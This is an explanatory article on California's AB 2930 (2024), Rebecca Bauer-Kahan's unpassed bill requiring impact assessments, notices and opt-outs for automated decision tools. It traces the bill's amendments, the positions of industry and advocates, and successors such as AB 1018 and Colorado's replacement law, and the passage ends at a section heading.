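# California's AB 2930 (2024): what Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on algorithmic discrimination would have required

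## The bill's history and the decisions it covered

AB 2930 was a 2024 California bill on AI systems that make or help make decisions about people's jobs, housing, credit, health care, education and other necessities. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is a Democratic member of the State Assembly, the lower house of the legislature. The bill would have required companies and public bodies to check these systems for discrimination and tell people when one was being used to make decisions about them. It passed the Assembly, but Senate amendments removed most of its scope, and it never became law. The last version to cover all these fields is dated July 3, 2024 (the "July text").

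California already had two broad laws against discrimination. The Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles everyone to full and equal treatment by all businesses, regardless of race, sex, disability, immigration status or other listed trait. The Fair Employment and Housing Act covers work and housing, and the state's Civil Rights Department enforces it in court. The July text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) counted as algorithmic discrimination only what these or other state and federal laws already forbid.

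The bill added a set of duties around the software, modeled on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, guidance that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued on October 4, 2022. *AB 2930* (2024), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces the bill to four of the Blueprint's five principles: systems should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, people should get notice and an explanation, and people should have a human alternative. It does not list the fifth principle, data privacy. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee, so its staff were assessing their own chair's bill.

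### From AB 331 to AB 1018

In 2023, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 331, which was much the same as AB 2930 except that it would also have let individuals sue. Two Assembly policy committees approved it, but it died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which screens bills for their cost to the state.

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 on February 15, 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first Senate hearing, records Assembly votes of 8 to 3 in the privacy committee, 9 to 2 in the judiciary committee, 11 to 4 in the appropriations committee and 50 to 14 on the floor. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on July 2 and passed it 9 to 2. Amendments the next day produced the July text.

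On August 15, the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill to employment decisions, reportedly to reduce its cost. According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill because of that cut and planned to return with a stronger one. Her reaction is understandable, because two state agencies were already drafting rules that KQED expected to curb AI discrimination at work, so the committee had kept the area where a new statute would add least. Final amendments on August 28 renamed the "automated decision tool" an "automated decision system". CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024) records that on August 31 Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had the bill moved to the inactive file, which holds measures that are not going to a vote. The bill died when the two-year session ended that night.

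AB 1018, introduced in 2025, was the stronger bill. Its sponsors were the California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). The bill passed the Assembly 50 to 16 on June 2, 2025, then cleared Senate Judiciary 11 to 2 and Senate Appropriations 5 to 2. Bauer-Kahan paused it on September 12, shortly before the year's session closed. According to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), the pause was meant to allow more time for stakeholders and for talks with the governor's office. CalMatters (2025) reported more than 70 opponents, and Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns helped stop the bill. These accounts are broadly consistent,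 since the bill had the votes to reach the Senate floor but still needed Governor Gavin Newsom's signature.

AB 1018 sat in the inactive file for eleven months. It came out on August 21, 2026, and was amended that day and again on August 28, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026). By August 30 it was ready for a final Senate vote, the last action listed on CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026), the official list of actions on Assembly bills, has no entry for it on August 31 or September 1. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, reports in its *Bill Tracker* that AB 1018 failed to pass the Senate by the end-of-session deadline and is dead. It gives no reason for the failure.

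### What counted as a tool, and who answered for it

AB 2930's requirements depended on the term "automated decision tool". The July text defined this as any AI system or service that either makes a consequential decision by itself or is a "substantial factor" in one. It defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

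The February version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) was narrower, covering only systems "specifically developed and marketed" for consequential decisions or specifically modified for them. The July version dropped those words, which matters a good deal for general-purpose AI. Suppose an office manager pastes forty résumés into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. The chatbot is probably not a tool under the February wording, because nobody built or sold it for hiring, but it is one under the July wording because the manager uses it for that purpose.

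The bill put duties on developers and deployers. A *developer* designs, codes or produces a tool, or substantially modifies an AI system so that it can make consequential decisions or play a substantial part in them. The product can be for the developer's own use or someone else's. A *deployer*, typically an employer, landlord or lender, uses a tool to make a consequential decision. The July text also named local government agencies, developers, and any contractor or agent of a deployer as deployers. A bank that builds its own credit model would be both developer and deployer, and a staffing agency that screens applicants for a client would be a deployer alongside the client. Neither definition has a size threshold, though small deployers were exempt from some of the duties.

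The July text leaves unclear whether the company that made the system in the chatbot case would count as a developer. If use alone turns a general system into a tool, then under a literal reading the company has "produced" a tool and become a developer without meaning to. The definition of developer includes the words "for the intended purpose", but they come after the clause on modifying a system, and a court could read them as limiting only that clause.

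State agencies had their own category, "state government deployer", and a slower timetable. They would have had to list their existing tools by January 1, 2026. The California Privacy Protection Agency would then have phased in their duties, starting with the riskiest tools, with full compliance by January 1, 2031. CalMatters' copy of the official summary of the August 28 version does not include this timetable.

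### From "controlling" to "substantial" factor

In February the bill covered a system only if it made the decision or was a "controlling factor" in it, and did not define "controlling". In April Bauer-Kahan replaced the word with "substantial". The July text defined a substantial factor as an element of the decision process that is "capable of altering the outcome".

A company might use software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting everyone below 60, with a recruiter who reviews each recommendation and always approves it. Under the February wording, the company has a decent argument that the bill does not apply, because the recruiter is free to disagree, so she controls the decision and the score is only advice. Under the July wording, that argument fails because a higher score would have got a rejected applicant through, so the score was capable of altering the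 outcome. The argument would also fail if the recruiter overruled the software half the time.

Labor, consumer and privacy groups had asked for this change. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a coalition that included TechEquity, Oakland Privacy and SEIU California wanted to stop deployers from escaping the bill by having a person rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. Business trade associations also disliked "controlling factor", but they had listed it among the terms that needed to be clearer or narrower, and the amendment went against them.

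According to the committee's analysis, Bauer-Kahan did not want the bill to cover an algorithm whose role is minor and "incapable of altering the outcome". But the bill's definition of "substantial factor" used only the second test, whether the algorithm could alter the outcome. A personality quiz that contributes 2 percent of an applicant's total score would therefore be a substantial factor despite its minor role, because it could decide a close contest. The definition clearly excludes software that has no bearing on the result, such as a program that schedules the interviews.

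AB 1018's definition no longer refers to factors. According to the summary on CalMatters, it covers systems that materially affect people and are "designed or used to assist or replace" human discretion. The word "assist" also covers the recruiter's score, and leaves less room for dispute. To limit this broad definition, the bill excludes spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets, among other things.

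### The thirteen fields

The July text defined a consequential decision as one that had a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's life and concerned a listed subject. The definition began with access to government benefits or services and penalties imposed by government. It then listed thirteen numbered fields, for which the bill covered decisions about access, cost, terms, availability and "impact".

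| Field | What the July text listed under it |
|---|---|
| 1. Employment | Pay or promotion; hiring or termination; automated task allocation that sorts employees in order to set material terms of their work |
| 2. Education and vocational training | Assessment or placement; detecting cheating or plagiarism; accreditation; certification; admissions or enrollment; discipline; evaluation; financial aid or scholarships |
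| 3. Housing or lodging | Rentals and short-term lodging included |
| 4. Essential utilities | Electricity; heat; water; internet or telecommunications; transportation |
| 5. Family planning | No further detail |
| 6. Adoption, reproduction and child protection | Adoption services; reproductive services; assessments related to child protective services |
| 7. Health care or health insurance | Mental health, dental and vision care included |
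| 8. Financial services | Services from mortgage companies, mortgage brokers and creditors included |
| 9. Criminal justice | Risk assessments for pretrial hearings; sentencing; parole |
| 10. Legal services | No further detail |
| 11. Private arbitration | No further detail |
| 12. Mediation | No further detail |
| 13. Voting | No further detail |

The August texts kept the first row. The other twelve fields went, and so did government benefits and penalties.

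In employment, education, utilities and criminal justice, the bill covered only the kinds of decisions it listed. Software that only reminds employees about training falls outside the employment list, and the criminal justice list does not mention probation by name, although Bauer-Kahan's own statement for the bill gave it as an example. For housing, health care and finance, the bill named the field and a few inclusions, but everything else in the field was covered too. That would include a tenant-screening score, a program that sets rents, or one that decides whether an insurer pays for an operation. The first test would still exclude a hotel's pricing software, even though it affects the cost of lodging, because a few dollars on a night's stay hardly has a significant effect on anyone's life.

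Between February and July, the list grew only in education, which gained placement, enrollment, discipline and evaluation. The bill also added "access" to its existing wording on the cost, terms and availability of the thirteen fields. This may matter for advertising. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites a federal case, since settled, over Meta's use of algorithms that relied partly on race, national origin and sex to choose who saw housing ads. It is debatable whether choosing the audience for an apartment ad is a decision about "access to" housing, but the added word made that easier to argue.

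In their analysis of the bill, the Assembly committee's staff cited cases from the largest fields. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring program that marked women down because it had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés. ProPublica found in 2016 that a program for predicting reoffending in Broward County, Florida, wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. A 2007 calculator for estimating the odds of a safe vaginal birth after a cesarean gave Black and Latino patients lower odds, so doctors performed more cesareans on them. The news site The Markup found that lenders in 2019 were 80 percent more likely to reject Black mortgage applicants than similar white ones, though this figure does not isolate the software's effect on lenders' decisions. The staff cited no comparable case for utilities, arbitration, mediation or voting.

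One exemption applied across all thirteen fields. The February text excluded only "cybersecurity-related technology". By July the exclusion also covered technology designed to detect or respond to fraud, identity theft, harassment, "malicious or deceptive activities or any illegal activity". Many of the scores used to deny people things are fraud scores. A system that flags a benefits claim as suspicious and freezes the payment decides access to a government benefit, yet it looks exempt. The education row covers plagiarism detectors by name, but the exemption, on its face, excludes them as detectors of deception. Senate Judiciary's staff recognized the risk and suggested that Bauer-Kahan follow Colorado, which had enacted a similar law that May. Colorado's exemption does not cover technology that makes consequential decisions or weighs substantially in them, but the July text has no such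 limit.

### One standard for every sector

Business opponents thought the bill was too broad. Trade associations told the Assembly committee that it applied to "every industry imaginable" without singling out the high-risk uses within each. In a separate letter, the California Chamber of Commerce agreed that companies should reduce bias, but noted that bias exists with or without software and asked for "caution and precision" while the technology was developing. The Consumer Technology Association objected to the word "any" because it would require a deployer to assess every tool it used, even one that presented no significant risk.

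The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that does not favor leaving algorithms unregulated, also opposed the bill. It called the bill a "one-size-fits all" answer to a problem too complex for a single set of standards. It wrote that general principles for evaluating these systems may exist, but that applying them depends heavily on context. This objection is harder to answer than the Consumer Technology Association's, because the definition of a consequential decision already excludes trivial uses but doesn't specify how a hospital's evaluation should differ from a landlord's. The July text did make each organization's safeguards depend on the tool's use and context, the organization's size and resources, and the cost of the available methods, but it left companies to make those adjustments.

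Banks, insurers and hospitals wanted a full exemption from the bill. Separate coalitions for finance, insurance and health care argued that other laws already regulated them and that more regulation would disrupt their operations. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued on lenders' behalf that existing risk-management rules already require financial institutions to run AI in a "safe, sound and fair manner", as with any other technology.

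In their analysis, Assembly committee staff argued that the bill was less sweeping than it looked, because the only policy outcome it prescribed was no discrimination on grounds that civil rights law protects. They said most of the rest required developers and deployers, who knew the systems best, to think about them before releasing them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis replied to the regulated industries that the bill was cumulative, meaning that it left every other legal duty and remedy in place. That settles any worry about conflict with existing anti-discrimination law, but it doesn't answer a bank that complains of duplication, since a cumulative law adds to what the bank must comply with. A full reply would have gone through the banking, insurance and hospital rules and shown where they fail to address discrimination by software, which neither analysis does.

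Some companies supported the bill, and several of its allies wanted it to cover less. Microsoft and Workday, which sells software for managing staff, backed it in April. Neither is on the Senate committee's list of supporters in July, and KQED later counted Microsoft among those who lobbied against the bill. The coalition that included SEIU California asked for the management of existing employees to be removed, arguing that AI can harm workers in many ways besides discrimination and that other laws already apply. The California Nurses Association wanted everything after hiring removed. The August cut exempted the industries that had asked for it and kept only employment, the field that some of the bill's allies had wanted to narrow.

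In 2026 Bauer-Kahan took the opposite approach with AB 1018, keeping many sectors and making allowances within them. The Orange County Business Council, which opposed both bills, describes the changes in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). The changes removed several uses in education and limited the part on government to access to benefits and services. They added accommodations for organizations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA and for some work on medical devices, and a clarification about financial privacy rules. Developers no longer had to carry out impact assessments. The council called the changes a meaningful improvement but still opposed the bill, as did the hospitals.

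California has since regulated some of the employment decisions that AB 2930 would have covered. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses" act. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and if they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the output. Both thresholds are higher than AB 2930's "capable of altering the outcome", and neither rule covers hiring, so the act doesn't affect the recruiter who approves every score. Alajaji writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had opposed AB 2930 for setting one standard across too many settings. She lists SB 947, which applies only to employment, among the year's wins.

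## Impact assessments and the ban on tools with an unresolved risk

AB 2930 was meant to catch discrimination before a tool was used to judge anyone. The company that built the tool would have had to complete an impact assessment, a written evaluation of the tool and its risks, and the company that used it would often have had to complete one for that use. Neither could have gone ahead while its own assessment showed a reasonable risk of discrimination.

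### From the developer to the deployer

The July text of AB 2930 would have required a developer to assess a tool before offering it to any deployer, and again every year. For tools on the market or in use before January 1, 2025, companies would have had until the end of that year to make the first assessment.

The bill would have required a developer that sold or licensed a tool to give the deployer the results of its assessment, along with documentation. The documentation had to cover the tool's intended uses, its known limitations (including foreseeable risks of discrimination), the type of data behind it, how the developer had checked its validity and explainability, and the deployer's duties under the bill. It also had to include any technical information the deployer needed to explain the tool to the people it was used to evaluate. Before the amendments of June 24, 2024, the bill required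 only the documentation, so a deployer might never have seen the assessment.

The bill would have let developers withhold trade secrets. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) warned that companies rely on that exception too much, and Bauer-Kahan agreed to copy a safeguard from Colorado. As amended on July 3, the bill would have required a developer that withheld information to tell the deployer and explain why.

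The deployer then had to assess its own use of the tool before starting and every year after that. It could skip the assessment before first use if it met four conditions:

- it used the tool only as the developer intended
- it made no substantial modifications
- the developer had done its own required assessment
- the developer had handed over the documentation

An employer that licenses a résumé scorer and follows the instructions would meet all four, provided that the vendor had done its part.

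It is unclear how long this exemption would have lasted. The bill excuses the deployer from an assessment "before using" the tool. Read literally, it still requires the yearly assessments. The Senate committee's staff seem to have read the exemption more broadly, because they wrote that deployers must complete assessments unless they meet the conditions, and didn't mention a later one. So the employer would either have had about a year before its first assessment of the scorer or never have had to assess it.

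A "substantial modification" required a new assessment. The July text defined this as a new version, release or update that materially changes a tool's uses, intended uses or outcomes. Before June, a change of use had counted only if it affected the tool's "principal" use. The new assessment was due "as soon as feasible", not before release, so an updated tool could be scoring people before its developer had finished assessing it. For software that changes every few weeks, this rule might have mattered more than the one for new tools.

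### What each assessment had to contain

Both assessments had to state the tool's purpose, benefits and intended settings. They had to describe its outputs and their role in the decision, the categories of personal information it processed, and how people would use or monitor it. Both also had to analyze the risk of discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability and every other legally protected classification. The two assessments differed in four ways.

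| Subject | Developer's assessment | Deployer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Traits the tool measures | No separate item | Which personal traits it measures, by what method, and why they are relevant to the decision |
| Match with the developer's documentation | No such item | How far the deployer's use follows or departs from it |
| Response to the risk of discrimination | Measures the developer has taken | Safeguards in place or planned, including whether changes to the tool, accommodations for accessibility problems or less discriminatory methods could help |
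| Validity, reliability and relevance | How the developer has evaluated the tool | How someone has evaluated the tool, or will |

The first row shows a weak point in the scheme. A résumé scorer might mark people down for gaps between jobs, which could count against women who took time off to raise children. A discrimination lawyer would soon ask whether such gaps predict performance, but only the deployer's assessment had to address that question for each trait. If the deployer was excused, nobody had to do so, although the developer still had to describe how it had evaluated the tool's relevance as a whole.

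A developer would have had to analyze discrimination "resulting from the deployer's use" before it had any deployers, so its first assessment would have been a forecast. The June amendments made this harder by deleting wording that had limited each company's description of its safeguards to risks it already knew about.

### The governance program and small deployers

The bill also required developers and deployers to have a governance program, a standing set of safeguards for finding, measuring and managing foreseeable risks of discrimination. At least one employee had to run it. That employee could report a good-faith belief that a tool broke the law, and the employer then had to investigate promptly and completely, but the bill did not give the employee power to stop the tool. The program also required a yearly review of company policies, and the company had to keep each assessment's results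 for five years, up from two in the February text.

The bill is carelessly drafted on this point. A deployer's program had to provide for impact assessments, while a developer's had to provide for compliance with the sections on documentation and on notices to individuals, even though the notice section applied only to deployers. Developers still had to assess their tools under a different section.

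Every developer and deployer would also have had to publish a policy summarizing the types of tools it used or offered and how it managed their risks.

Deployers with fewer than 55 employees would have been exempt from the assessments and the governance program, unless they had used a tool that affected more than 999 people in the previous calendar year. The cutoff was 25 employees until June 24. Because the count used the previous year's total, a company of 40 people could have scored 5,000 applicants in its first year with a tool and remained exempt until the next. It would still have had to publish a policy on managing the tool's risks. Developers had no size exemption, so a three-person startup selling a screening tool would have had to complete a full assessment.

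### An illustration: the résumé scorer

Suppose that an employer licenses a résumé scorer, and 500 men and 500 women apply. The scorer advances 100 of the men (20 percent) and 60 of the women (12 percent). These figures are invented for illustration. The usual comparison divides the lower rate by the higher one:

$$\frac{60/500}{100/500} = \frac{0.12}{0.20} = 0.6$$

Federal guidelines adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The scorer fails this test because 60 women advanced and at least 80 would have had to. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent. The order could not repeal the federal employment statute or change California law.

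A ratio doesn't account for sample size. With 1,000 applicants, if the scorer favored neither sex, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. If 10 of 50 men and 6 of 50 women advance, the ratio is still 0.6, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

Under the July text, the test was whether the assessment identified a "reasonable risk" of algorithmic discrimination. The text did not define "reasonable" or set a ratio, a statistical test or a minimum sample. That avoids a crude cutoff, but two employers with the same numbers could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. Unequal results are also not automatically illegal, because an employer can defend a selection method as necessary for the job. This employer could write down the 0.6, argue that the scorer measures real qualifications, and conclude that there is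 no reasonable risk of *unlawful* discrimination.

The employer also can't know these figures before it uses the scorer, so an assessment before first use would have to rely on the vendor's tests or a trial run on old applications. The real figures would first appear in a yearly assessment, and if the four conditions excused the employer from those too, none of its own assessments would ever cover them. The vendor had to reassess the scorer every year, but the bill didn't require the vendor's customers to send back their results. The governance program, whose safeguards had to "measure" foreseeable risks, would then be the only provision likely to make the employer work out the ratio.

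### From a ban on results to a ban on identified risks

The February text barred deployers from using discriminatory tools. In April, Bauer-Kahan extended the ban to developers, who under that text had to assess their tools but were not clearly prohibited from releasing discriminatory ones, according to the staff analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). The April version prohibited anyone from using or offering a tool that "results in" algorithmic discrimination.

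The California Legislature's June 24 amendments replaced the earlier provision. Under the amended bill, a deployer whose assessment identified a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination could not use the tool until it had mitigated the risk. A developer that found such a risk under conditions reasonably likely to occur in California could not offer the tool until it had mitigated the risk.

The new ban was stricter in one respect, because it could have stopped a tool before any applicant missed out on a job. A prosecutor would have needed to prove only that the assessment had identified a risk and the company had carried on anyway, not that the tool had discriminated against anyone. In other respects the ban was much weaker. An employer whose scorer discriminated would have broken the April version of the rule whether or not it had ever checked, but would have broken the July version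 only if its own assessment had identified the risk.

The deployer's ban applied only when an assessment "performed by a deployer" identified a risk. A deployer excused from an assessment under the four conditions, or small enough to be exempt, might therefore never trigger the ban, even if the developer's documentation warned of a risk. For off-the-shelf tools, protection would come mostly from the developer's ban, which depended on how well the developer had predicted its customers' use.

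The bill would have given companies a reason to assess their tools superficially, because a thorough test might find a risk that forced them to stop selling the product. A company that skipped the analysis would have broken the duty to assess, and the state could have asked to see the document. But the bill set no standard for how deep the analysis had to go, so a thin one that covered every required item would have been hard to fault.

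In April, the coalition that included SEIU California asked for "unbiased, independent auditors" and for a requirement to assess and mitigate every form of discrimination. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the coalition's requests that the amendments answered, and this request is not on the list. The July text still let companies assess themselves. With outside auditors, companies would not have judged the tools they hoped to sell or use, but they would presumably have paid the auditors, and the bill gave auditors no test to apply.

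The bill also left unclear when the ban would have ended. Consumer Reports, Equal Rights Advocates, the Greenlining Institute and others told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a company would have to wait until it had "addressed and resolved" the adverse impact. But the bill used the word "mitigated", which usually means reduced. If the employer adjusts the scorer so that 70 women advance instead of 60, the ratio rises to 0.7 and the risk is lower. The text doesn't specify whether that would have been enough to end the ban, and nobody outside the company would have had to confirm it.

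### "Unlawful" discrimination and Google's objection

The June amendments also changed the kind of discrimination companies would have to look for. Algorithmic discrimination had meant that a tool contributed to "unjustified" differential treatment or impacts disfavoring people because of a protected trait. After businesses complained that this was unclear, the amendments replaced it with "unlawful discrimination", which covered only what state or federal law already forbade.

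The change probably made little difference in employment, because employment law already covers selection methods that have unequal effects without good reason. It could matter more in other areas, because California courts have generally read the Unruh Act to require intentional discrimination. A business whose software unintentionally disfavored a group might have acted unjustifiably without breaking the law, unless another statute applied.

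Google had asked for this change. In its letter opposing the bill, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it argued that "unjustified" created a new legal concept with no clear limits, and that the law should not apply different standards of discrimination to software and human decision-makers. It wrote that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with AI, and that the legislature should clarify the existing civil rights laws if there was any doubt. Google accepted that a law could require impact assessments, governance and transparency, and punish companies that neglected them. But it objected to a separate ban on discrimination by software, which it thought would cause confusion even if the bill covered only conduct that was already unlawful.

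Google also wanted "contributes to" replaced with "results in", but it didn't get that change. Suppose that the scorer's ranking and a recruiter's own preferences together produce the gap between men and women. The scorer has contributed to the gap, but lawyers could argue at length about whether the gap results from it.

Once "unlawful" was in the text, Google's main argument became much weaker, because the same conduct now counted as discrimination whether a person or a program was responsible. The bill still treated software differently, since companies had to check their tools for bias before use and every year, while a manager who reads résumés herself has no such duty. There is a reasonable case for this difference, because a company can test a program on thousands of sample applications before it affects anyone, which it can't do with a manager. The Consumer Reports coalition backed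 the bill on similar grounds, stressing that companies would have to test for discriminatory outcomes and mitigate them before selling or using a tool.

The committee's staff wrote that because the bill only added to existing law, complying with it would be irrelevant in lawsuits under other laws. This would have protected victims, since an employer couldn't have used a clean assessment as a defense, but it would also have given careful companies no legal credit for their care.

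### The retreat from assessments in Colorado and California

Colorado did offer such credit. Its law, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that completed an impact assessment, ran a risk management program and met the law's other requirements would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could try to prove otherwise. The law's definition of discrimination, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), used the "results in" wording that Google wanted.

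In principle, this design gave companies more reason to look for risks than California's did. The duty covered risks that a company should have foreseen, so failing to look was no excuse, and a proper assessment improved the company's position in court. Under California's bill, an assessment could only have hurt the company that made it.

Colorado's version, passed in 2024, never took effect, so no one will find out how it would have worked. The state postponed its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In April, a federal court blocked its enforcement during a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*; Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. In November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described the 2024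 law as "never implemented".

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. Developers must still give deployers documentation much like AB 2930's, covering a tool's uses, training data and limitations, but without assessment results. The bill leaves discrimination to existing law, with rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers. This is close to what Google had asked of California, except that Google was willing to accept impact assessments.

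The US Chamber of Commerce was still not satisfied. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado for at least twelve more months to comply with the rules under the new law.

Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill, AB 1018, also lost requirements as it was amended. According to the summaries on CalMatters, its early versions required developers to evaluate their tools' performance and deployers to submit the tools to third-party audits, as the advocates had demanded in 2024. Amendments removed the audits and turned the evaluations into impact assessments. Later amendments, in August 2026, removed the assessments too. The last version, as summarized there, includes instructions from developers, disclosures to people who receive an adverse decision, and a chance to appeal. Its definition of an "adverse outcome" matches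 the one in Colorado's new law almost word for word.

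## Notice, explanation, correction and opting out

AB 2930 would also have given rights to the people a tool evaluated. Suppose one of the 440 women the résumé scorer rejected had spent two years at home with a child, but the scorer misread a date on her résumé and counted four.

### Before the decision

The California Legislature's July text required the employer to tell her that it was using an automated tool before the tool made the decision or contributed to it. This duty applied whenever the tool was a substantial factor, even if a recruiter made the final choice. The employer also had to give her:

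- the tool's purpose and the employer's contact details
- the personal traits the tool measured, how it measured them and how they contributed to the decision
- the format of the tool's outputs and how the employer used them
- a summary of the latest impact assessment
- enough information to ask for an alternative to the tool, if she was entitled to one

A notice about the scorer might state that it reads each applicant's work history, deducts points for gaps between jobs, gives a score from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting everyone below 60. An applicant with gaps would then have known about the penalty in time to explain them on her résumé. Even an employer that didn't have to do its own impact assessment would have had to name the traits being scored, although it wouldn't have had to justify them.

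The bill doesn't specify whose assessment the employer would have had to summarize. An employer that hadn't done its own would presumably have summarized the vendor's. The bill also doesn't set any minimum content for the summary. Because every applicant would have received the summary, companies would have had another reason to keep their assessments bland.

Employers, like developers, could withhold trade secrets as long as they said so and gave a reason. Those secrets might include how much each trait counts toward the score.

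The employer would have had to send the notice directly to the applicant if possible, and otherwise publish it in a way likely to reach her. The notice had to be in plain language and available in formats accessible to people who are blind or have other disabilities. The employer also had to provide it in English, in any language that at least 1 percent of Californians spoke "as of the most recent United States Census", and in any other language it regularly used with applicants. The 2020 census had no question about what languages people speak, so employers would probably have used the Census Bureau's yearly survey instead. Based on that survey, they would have needed to provide the notice in at least Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese, as well as English.

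Small deployers would have had all of these duties too, because their exemption covered only the assessments and the governance program. A shop with ten employees that licensed the scorer would have had to send a translated notice to everyone who applied. The vendor would have had to supply the technical details, but the notices might still have been the bill's largest cost for a business that small.

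### After the decision

If an employer used an automated tool in rejecting an applicant, the bill would have required it to give her a "simple and actionable explanation" of the main factors, logic and information about her that led to the decision. The employer would also have had to tell her what role the tool played and let her correct any wrong personal data it had processed. Legislators seem to have added the explanation and the right to correct data between April and late June 2024. Both appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the June 24 version but not in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis.

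The bill did not define "actionable". A letter telling an applicant that the scorer had counted a four-year gap would probably qualify, because she could spot the mistake, but one that gave only her score would hardly do so. Read literally, the bill would have required the explanation to cover the whole decision and not only the tool's part in it. An employer whose recruiter turned her down for some other reason would have had to disclose that reason too, which employers seldom do.

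The employer would have had to give this explanation to all 1,000 applicants, including anyone it hired, whether or not they asked for it. The bill set no deadline for giving it.

The right to correct data was limited. Suppose the correct date would have raised her score from 54 to 63, above the cutoff. Under the bill, the employer had to let her correct the date, but it did not have to run the scorer again, reconsider her or reopen the job. The correction might have helped her with the next vacancy, if the employer kept her file. The right also covered only incorrect data. Her two-year gap was real, so she couldn't have used the right to challenge the scorer for counting the gap against her.

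The bill would have barred deployers, state agencies and developers from retaliating against anyone for using these rights. This protection would have mattered most to employees, who might hesitate to question their employer's decision about a promotion. An applicant who asked for an alternative to automated scoring and then didn't get the job would have struggled to prove that the request was the reason.

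### Who could have opted out

AB 2930 turned the White House Blueprint's principle of a human alternative into a right to ask for "an alternative selection process or accommodation". The employer had to agree only if it based the decision solely on the tool's output and an alternative was technically feasible. It could also ask the person making the request for information to identify them and the decision, and could refuse if they didn't provide it.

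The test for opting out was much harder to meet than the one for notice. If a hiring tool automatically rejected everyone who scored below 60, an applicant could have opted out, because the decision would rest on the tool's output alone and a person could read her résumé instead.

The bill left unclear whether applicants could opt out of automated screening when a person made the final choice. Suppose a scoring tool passes the best 160 résumés to a recruiter, who chooses among them, and an applicant is screened out without anyone at the company reading her résumé. She could have opted out if the "decision" was the choice to drop her, which rested solely on the score, but not if it was the recruiter's choice of whom to hire. The bill listed "hiring or termination" as a decision without breaking hiring into stages, so either reading is possible. The timing is also unclear, because nobody knows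 before the scoring which applicants the recruiter will see. Either everyone could have opted out in advance or the right arose only after a rejection, and the bill gave no deadline that might settle which.

If a recruiter read every file with the automated score beside it, an applicant would have received a notice but could not have opted out. This was probably true even if the recruiter approved every recommendation without thinking, although such approval no longer kept the employer outside the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis described the opt-out as limited to decisions "over which there is no human discretion", and this recruiter has discretion but doesn't use it.

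Even a successful request didn't guarantee a human reader. An "alternative selection process" could be a written test, or perhaps different software.

Business trade associations told the Assembly committee that the opt-out was unworkable, singling out the "technically feasible" condition. They had a point, because an alternative can be technically feasible but unaffordable. An employer can always pay people to read résumés, for example. If 1,000 applicants had all opted out of automatic scoring, the employer would have had to evaluate each of them another way, and the bill made no exception for cost. Nobody knew how many people would opt out, so it was unclear how serious this problem would be.

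Staff at the California Privacy Protection Agency wanted the opt-out to also cover decisions in which a tool "played a substantial role". Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a July 11 memo to the agency's board, recommended making this one of several conditions for supporting the bill. Staff had already suggested the change to Bauer-Kahan, who said she needed more time to consider it. Mahoney thought the June amendments had improved the notices, but they had left the opt-out unchanged.

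The bill limited the opt-out to cases in which nobody was reading the files. Applicants need an opt-out most in those cases, but it also costs employers the most, and an employer could have avoided that cost by paying someone to approve the tool's output without reviewing it. The staff's version would have closed that loophole. It would also have cost little where a recruiter already reads every file, since the employer could hide the score.

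### The Privacy Agency's rules

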